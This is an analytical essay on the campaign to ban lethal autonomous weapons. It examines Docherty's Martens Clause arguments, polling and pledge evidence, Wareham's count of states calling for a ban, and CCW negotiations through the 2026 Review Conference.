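Docherty derived two duties from the principles of humanity. The first is to treat people humanely, which she said takes both the compassion to want to do less harm and the judgment to work out how. She quoted the ICRC lawyer Jean Pictet, who held that capturing an enemy is better than wounding him, and wounding him better than killing him. She argued that a machine that has never felt pain cannot share anyone else's, so it would have no motive to hold back. She also cited the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who had examined attempts to program ethics into robots and found that they worked only in constrained environments.

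This is close to the 2012 argument and has the same weakness. A designer could instruct a weapon to follow Pictet's order of preference without giving it feelings. How well it would follow the instruction in a street battle is an engineering question, and Sharkey's findings describe the robots of their time.

A footnote in *Heed the Call* classes both human beings and fully autonomous weapons as "actors" that must comply with the principles of humanity. But the laws of war place duties on states and people, not on weapons such as landmines. It would have been better to ask whether a commander who deploys a fully autonomous weapon is treating its victims humanely.

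The second duty is to respect human life and dignity. On life, the report mostly returns to the reasonable commander and the human resistance to killing. Its argument about dignity is stronger and builds on *Shaking the Foundations*. Christof Heyns had told the CCW in 2016 that people whom machines target become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Enemy soldiers have dignity too, which gave Docherty a new answer to Schmitt's example of an empty desert with troops but no civilians. Her earlier answer, the history of cluster munitions, had relied on armies later using the weapon elsewhere.

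Docherty wrote that a killing undermines dignity if the killer does not take into account the worth of the individual victim. That standard would also condemn much of ordinary warfare. Gunners who shell a trench from ten miles away know nothing about the individuals in it. She could reply that a human being at least decided to attack those people in that place, and could have decided not to. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against the same trench has arguably made the same decision. Her objection is much more persuasive against a weapon that roams a wide area for days and finds its own victims.

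### Whose conscience?

To find the public conscience, Docherty followed the jurist Theodor Meron and looked at the opinions of both the public and governments. The polls she cited all found majorities against the weapons, though not large ones:

- In Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, 55% were opposed, 39% of them strongly if one counts against the whole sample. Among active-duty military personnel it was 73%.
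- A 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative reached more than 1,000 people in 54 countries and found 56% opposed. About a third of all respondents gave as their reason that humans should always make life-and-death decisions.
- Ipsos asked 11,500 people in 25 countries in 2017, and again 56% were opposed.
- In Belgium, 60% of about 1,000 people said in 2018 that their country should support efforts towards a ban, and 23% disagreed.

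The Ipsos average combines very different national results. According to a footnote in *Heed the Call*, 69% of Russians opposed the weapons, but 60% of Indians and 47% of Chinese respondents favoured using them. If polls are evidence of public conscience, these results suggest that in India it favours the weapons.

Answers also shift with the scenario. In two survey experiments published in 2016, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more supportive of developing the weapons when other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. The polls show that many people dislike the idea in the abstract, but not whether they would hold to that view in a war. Docherty conceded that the wording of questions can influence replies and that respondents may not be thinking morally at all. She therefore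 gave more weight to people who had studied the matter.

The scientists were the most numerous of these. More than 3,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban. The letter warned chiefly of an arms race and of weapons that would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", so it is better evidence of alarm about security than of moral revulsion. A pledge launched in July 2018 is stronger evidence of moral objection. Over 2,850 individuals and 223 companies and other organisations promised not to help develop or use the weapons, and declared that a machine should never make the decision to take a life. The pledge carries less weight as evidence because it is unclear how many of them had been offered such work.

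Some companies publicly gave up potential business. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian manufacturer, said in 2014 that it would not build killer robots and would put ethics before potential revenue. At Google, more than 3,000 employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In June 2018 the company agreed to leave the project when its contract expired and promised not to develop AI for weapons, a promise it withdrew in 2025. Maven was not a fully autonomous weapon, so the protest shows unease about military AI in general.

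In 2014, more than 160 religious leaders signed a declaration that called the weapons an affront to human dignity, and over 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners wrote a joint letter. Both were plain expressions of conscience, but the laureates' letter was not entirely independent of the campaign, since the Nobel Women's Initiative helped lead it and also sat on the campaign's steering committee.

The best evidence comes from governments. According to Human Rights Watch and IHRC, the African Group called for a ban in April 2018 and told the GGE that handing life-and-death decisions to machines was "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience". A regional bloc was applying the language of the Clause to these weapons in the forum that could prohibit them. The statement shows what those governments were prepared to say, but it cannot bind those that disagree. Docherty also treated support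 for human control as support for a ban, as campaigners had in 2015. That stretches the evidence, because states used "human control" in very different ways.

The appeal to public conscience was also partly circular. Human Rights Watch and IHRC recommended that governments voice opposition on Martens Clause grounds "in order further to develop the existing public conscience", so the campaign was asking for the statements it would then cite. This isn't improper, since moral opinion often changes through campaigning, but it means that the number of statements partly reflects how hard campaigners had worked.

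### The session of August 2018

Several states wanted the August talks to focus on whether the weapons could comply with international humanitarian law. In *Banning 'Killer Robots'*, the published version of her remarks to delegates on 29 August, Docherty (2018) replied that the Martens Clause is part of that law and obliges states to consider moral implications when they assess new technology. She said the weapons would fail the test on both counts. She still concluded that the law had a gap for a treaty to fill, and she asked for at least four weeks of negotiations in 2019.

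Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed a mandate for a new group to negotiate a legally binding instrument "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions", according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). France and Germany preferred a political declaration, which would not be legally binding.

Neither proposal was adopted. In *Mind the downward spiral*, Acheson (2018), a campaigner at Reaching Critical Will, names Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States as the countries that blocked anything more than further discussion, although most states wanted a treaty. On the day Docherty spoke, Joshua Dorosin, a US State Department lawyer, said it was "premature" to negotiate a treaty, a declaration or even a code of conduct. In *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*, Klare (2018) attributes the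 US position to American dislike of international constraints and determination to stay ahead in military AI. Britain also said it was not prepared to move to a negotiating mandate, according to UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations.

None of these objections depended on the Martens Clause. A state that wanted to keep its options open could agree that conscience matters and still say it was too early to negotiate, and under the consensus rule that was enough to block negotiations. ICT4Peace (2018) recorded that the talks ran eight hours over, until 1:10 on Saturday morning. They ended with a recommendation for ten more days of discussion in 2019. At the annual meeting in November, Russia insisted on cutting the ten days to seven, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

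### The guiding principles

The August session did produce a list of ten "possible guiding principles". The first is that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. The second is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Both sides could accept the second principle, because campaigners could read it as a step towards requiring human control and governments that saw no accountability gap could read it as confirmation that the existing rules were working.

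Another principle is that states should not anthropomorphise the technology. Heed the Call had arguably just done so by calling weapons "actors" and testing them for compassion. States should also consider how the technology might help them comply with the law. Acheson describes Brazil, Mexico and other Latin American countries refusing to accept any mention of "benefits", so this milder wording was probably the compromise. She also records the United States and Russia arguing that human rights law did not necessarily apply. The principles do not mention human rights law, but they do state that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's work.

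That phrase is the closest the principles come to the Martens Clause. The United Nations report of the 2018 session mentions the Clause by name only in the chair's summary, which records that Knut Dörmann, an ICRC lawyer, listed it among the criteria for reviewing new weapons. The report does not mention *Heed the Call*, but such records list papers from states and the ICRC, so the omission proves little about what delegates had read.

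The Clause was more prominent in 2019. One question put to delegates at the March session was what responsibility states and commanders have for autonomous weapons in light of the Clause, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. *Convergence* (2019), a survey of European positions by the Dutch peace group PAX, reports that Austria described the dictates of public conscience as a core part of customary law. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) notes that several delegations referred to the Clause and some thought certain autonomous weapons would be incompatible with it.

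States were appealing to public conscience before *Heed the Call* appeared. Ecuador did so at the Human Rights Council in 2013, Brazil called the Martens Clause a "keystone" at the first CCW meeting in 2014, and the African Group spoke four months before the report came out. The ICRC had also given delegates its own paper on the ethics of autonomous weapons in April 2018. Docherty collected the states' argument and gave it a fuller legal form. Some states may have used her version afterwards, but the 2019 summary does not attribute the argument to her.

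In March 2019 Human Rights Watch (2019) was still disputing the claim that existing law was adequate, arguing that years of debate over how it applied were a sign that it needed clarifying. The August session ended at 3:08 a.m. with another report that Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, called disappointing. The report added an eleventh principle, on "human-machine interaction", a phrase that does not commit states to human control. In November the CCW's annual meeting adopted all eleven principles, with talks to continue in 2020 and 2021. Article 36 (2019) pointed out that France and Germany, whose declaration had failed the year before, also presented the principles as a political declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism.

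## Stopping Killer Robots and the count of governments, 2020–2026

The Covid-19 pandemic delayed the GGE's first session of 2020 in Geneva from 10 August to 21 September. On 10 August, Human Rights Watch released a 55-page survey of what governments had said about autonomous weapons. The date suggests that it had planned the release for the session.

Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign from Human Rights Watch, researched and wrote the organization's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020). The Harvard clinic seems to have had no part in it. The cover and copyright page name only Human Rights Watch, and the acknowledgements list Docherty as a reviewer in her role as a senior researcher there.

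The earlier reports had argued for a ban on legal and moral grounds. Wareham set out to show how many governments already wanted one. She recommended a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit weapons that operate without it. States could negotiate the treaty as a CCW protocol, or in a separate process like those that banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

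### Sorting 97 governments

Wareham reviewed public statements made since the Human Rights Council debate of May 2013, including those at the UN General Assembly and at eight CCW meetings on the subject. She found 97 countries that had explained their views in a multilateral forum, 44 of them for the first time in 2013. Her entry for each country covers what it said about human control, whether it supported a ban and which meetings it attended. She counted 30 that had called for a ban.

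The entries cite a document or recording for almost every claim, so readers can check them. But a single remark could put a country on the list, as it did for Bolivia, whose statement in April 2015 was the only comment it had made on the subject. Another 40 CCW members have no entry because 20 had attended meetings without speaking and 20 had never attended.

Deciding whether a diplomatic statement amounted to a call for a ban took judgement, and some of the results are debatable.

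China matters most of the 30 governments because it is the only one that is a leading developer of these weapons. It called for a ban in April 2018 but later explained that it meant only their use, not their development or production, and by 2020 it had not explicitly repeated the call. Human Rights Watch (2020) disclosed this by marking China "use only" in its press release. Still, a ban on use alone would let an army build the weapons and keep them ready. Egypt, also on the list, wanted to prohibit research, testing and deployment as well, so the total of 30 combines two very different demands.

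Colombia's place on the list is harder to explain, because its entry records no call for a ban by the government itself. It records only a call in April 2018 for a treaty to retain meaningful human control, and a former president's support for a ban. Sri Lanka asked for much the same kind of treaty in 2019 but is not on the list. Zambia is not on it either, though it said in 2016 that "a ban must be on the table" and called for treaty negotiations in 2017.

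Germany is also missing, although its foreign minister called for a ban in 2018 and two coalition agreements had promised to work towards one. It was probably left out because German officials did not support treaty negotiations. Support for negotiations seems the right test, since a minister's speech changes little in Geneva if the country's delegation will not call for them.

Removing China and Colombia and adding Sri Lanka and Zambia would leave the total at 30. The number is therefore a fair estimate, but without China the list would include none of the countries that Wareham described as investing heavily in the technology.

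### From nine to thirty

The dates in the country entries give this series:

| When | Countries calling for a ban for the first time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Pakistan | 1 |
| May 2014 | Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See | 5 |
| 2015 | Bolivia, Ghana, Palestine, Zimbabwe | 9 |
| April 2016 | Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico, Nicaragua | 14 |
| December 2016 | Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru, Venezuela | 19 |
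| November 2017 | Brazil, Iraq, Uganda | 22 |
| April 2018 | Austria, China, Colombia, Djibouti | 26 |
| November 2018 | El Salvador, Morocco | 28 |
| 2019 | Jordan, Namibia | 30 |

Every country except Pakistan and Namibia first called for a ban in a month when the CCW was meeting. The main reports made no visible difference. Five countries joined in December 2016, just after *Making the Case* appeared, but five had also joined that April, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard brought only a memorandum. Four joined in April 2018 without a new main report, and none did in August 2018, the month of *Heed the Call*. Campaigners lobbied at all these meetings, so the reports may have helped over time, but the dates suggest that governments mostly spoke when they had a meeting to speak at. Four of the 30 countries (Egypt, Ghana, Namibia and Zimbabwe) were not CCW members and had no say in its decisions.

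By September 2026, 130 states had expressed support for a legally binding instrument, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring project. This figure is not comparable to Wareham's 30, because a binding instrument might regulate the weapons without banning them. South Africa, for example, had wanted a treaty to regulate them since 2018, so it belongs in the later count but not in Wareham's.

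Wareham also did not add countries to her list just because they belonged to a group that wanted a treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 125 members, had been calling since 2018 for a binding instrument containing both "prohibitions and regulations". Human Rights Watch said in its press release that most of the 97 countries, or at least 49, wanted a new treaty to retain human control. The entries show only about ten countries outside the 30 asking for binding rules or expressing interest in them, so "most" probably relies on group statements. Either way, well over 30 countries already supported a treaty in 2020, and a jump from 30 to 130 would exaggerate how much opinion had moved.

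Automated Decision Research also counted 76 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft text. Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the membership. This count is a better guide to what might happen in Geneva because it measures support for a particular next step, though it includes countries that joined only through a group statement, such as the African Group's.

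### What campaigners did with it

Stop Killer Robots published its own account in *New Human Rights Watch Report*. Wareham and Goose presented the findings at an online briefing for UN correspondents in Geneva. More than 185 media outlets in 40 countries covered the findings, most heavily in Germany and the UK, which the campaign called "key advocacy targets". The campaign also said the findings had prompted parliamentary questions, and that its members were using them to press political leaders for treaty negotiations.

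This account comes from the coalition that Wareham coordinated, and it describes attention, not changes of policy. The report's value for lobbying is clearer, whether or not it worked in any particular case, because a campaigner could use it to show a minister exactly what the country's diplomats had said and where they had stopped short.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC worked together again that October on *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, which used earlier treaties as models for the contents of a new one. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) and *An Agenda for Action* (2022) argued for negotiating outside the CCW, in an independent process or through the UN General Assembly. *A Hazard to Human Rights*, released in April 2025 before General Assembly consultations in New York, returned to human rights in both war and policing.

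The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer doubted that the campaign's strategy would work. In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), they compared it with the successful campaigns on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and concluded that it followed them too closely to suit a different problem. They recommended changes to its choice of forum, its arguments and the kind of rules it sought. They based this forecast on a few past cases and did not measure what the campaign had achieved. Their paper complements Carpenter's earlier research on how a weapon gets onto the agenda, which a campaign can achieve without getting a treaty.

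### The text of September 2026

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, produced no mandate to negotiate. Two years later the CCW's members asked the GGE to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, and adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026.

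The text contains the description of these weapons that governments had failed to agree on since 2014. It covers weapons and other technology operating together that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because the description depends on what a system can do, it seems to include a supervised weapon that could also kill unaided, which makes it closer to the Pentagon's 2012 definition than to Human Rights Watch's. It also includes killing, although Estonia, Ireland and Switzerland had questioned whether lethality was relevant.

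In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari finds it unclear which equipment counts as part of a weapon. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which he takes to mean that the weapon needs them to work. That would leave out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. In a network where different sensors and computers take turns finding and checking targets, the "weapon" could therefore consist of different equipment in each attack. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old. If Sari is right, it may also be hard to say which of the people running such a network had control.

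The best account of what the text says about human control comes from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week. The chair told delegates that the text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Italy added that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. Indirect control appears to be a weaker requirement than the human control of each attack that Human Rights Watch and Harvard had asked for in 2016, and could suit governments such as Israel's that wanted a looser standard. Cuba regretted that the text did not reflect its concern for "meaningful" control throughout a weapon's life.

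The text also includes measures on responsibility and accountability, but Brazil and Cuba complained that it no longer mentioned traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a weapon reached its decision. Traceability matters for the problem *Mind the Gap* describes, because a court trying to establish what a commander could have foreseen would need a record of how the weapon reached its decision. France, which was pleased with the text overall, said that states still had to work out how to put accountability into practice.

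The chair did not mention the Martens Clause in his summary, and Panama and Cuba said that ethical considerations had dropped out. Brazil objected that earlier drafts had contained clearer prohibitions. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced some of the most important changes at the last minute.

The critics still wanted to use what remained of the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the text did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch appealed to governments again on 12 November, four days before the Review Conference.

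### Why the opponents objected

At the preparatory meeting, Russia said that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing reason for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that the weapons had great advantages and could reduce harm. It called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. This was a small shift from 2019, when Russia dismissed the concept as subjective and irrelevant. It wanted the GGE to continue as a forum for discussion.

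The United States was more positive about the September text and did not reject a treaty outright. It said the group needed more time to examine how existing law applies to these weapons and when states should review a weapon again after modifying it. It proposed a mandate lasting several years, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In 2019 it had warned against stigmatising weapons that could have "military and humanitarian benefits". The questions it raised in 2026 are real, but treaty negotiators could also have worked on them.

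Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, names Israel as a third opponent. Wareham recorded in 2020 that Israel argued states should keep "an open mind" about the weapons because they might comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers. Arkin had made the same argument before the campaign began. Better sensors and software make the argument more plausible than it was in 2012, but whether it holds depends on how an army uses the weapon. It does not justify letting each government decide how much human control to require.

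### The Seventh Review Conference

Before the conference, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. Løvold (2026) reported the proposal in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, written for the advocacy group Lex International. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Panama had been on Wareham's list of ban supporters. Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand had not, and in 2019 New Zealand still planned to rely on existing law. The change of position by these three countries is stronger evidence of progress than the growing totals. China, which was on the list, had asked in September only for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

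Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the weapons. The resolution did not need consensus.

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty, as reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The count is lower than September's figure of 130, probably because it covers only positions taken at the conference.

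Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the draft through the last two days. On Thursday evening it still contained the word "negotiate", with "consider and formulate" as an alternative. On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared, a term nobody seemed able to explain, and supporters of a treaty then gave up the word "protocol". By about two on Saturday morning the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 the draft contained neither the phrase nor the word "negotiate".

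The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, since the group must now produce an instrument, not just elements of one. But the instrument doesn't have to be binding or prohibit anything, and any member can still block it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement that year. Stop Killer Robots called the decision a "watered-down mandate".

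The delay also makes the ban on blinding lasers a weaker precedent, because no army had widely deployed those weapons when they were banned. Activists told reporters that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflicts, though not on a large scale. A treaty agreed after 2028 may therefore have to take weapons away from armies that rely on them.

Løvold concluded that governments wanting binding rules would now have to seek them outside the CCW, as Human Rights Watch and Harvard had proposed in 2022. South Africa, which wants a treaty, had warned in September that moving the talks could deepen divisions. Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most able to develop and use the weapons. Human Rights Watch and Harvard had counted on stigma to influence such states. But autonomy may be harder to stigmatize than landmines,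 because an army can add it to an ordinary drone with software that outsiders cannot see.
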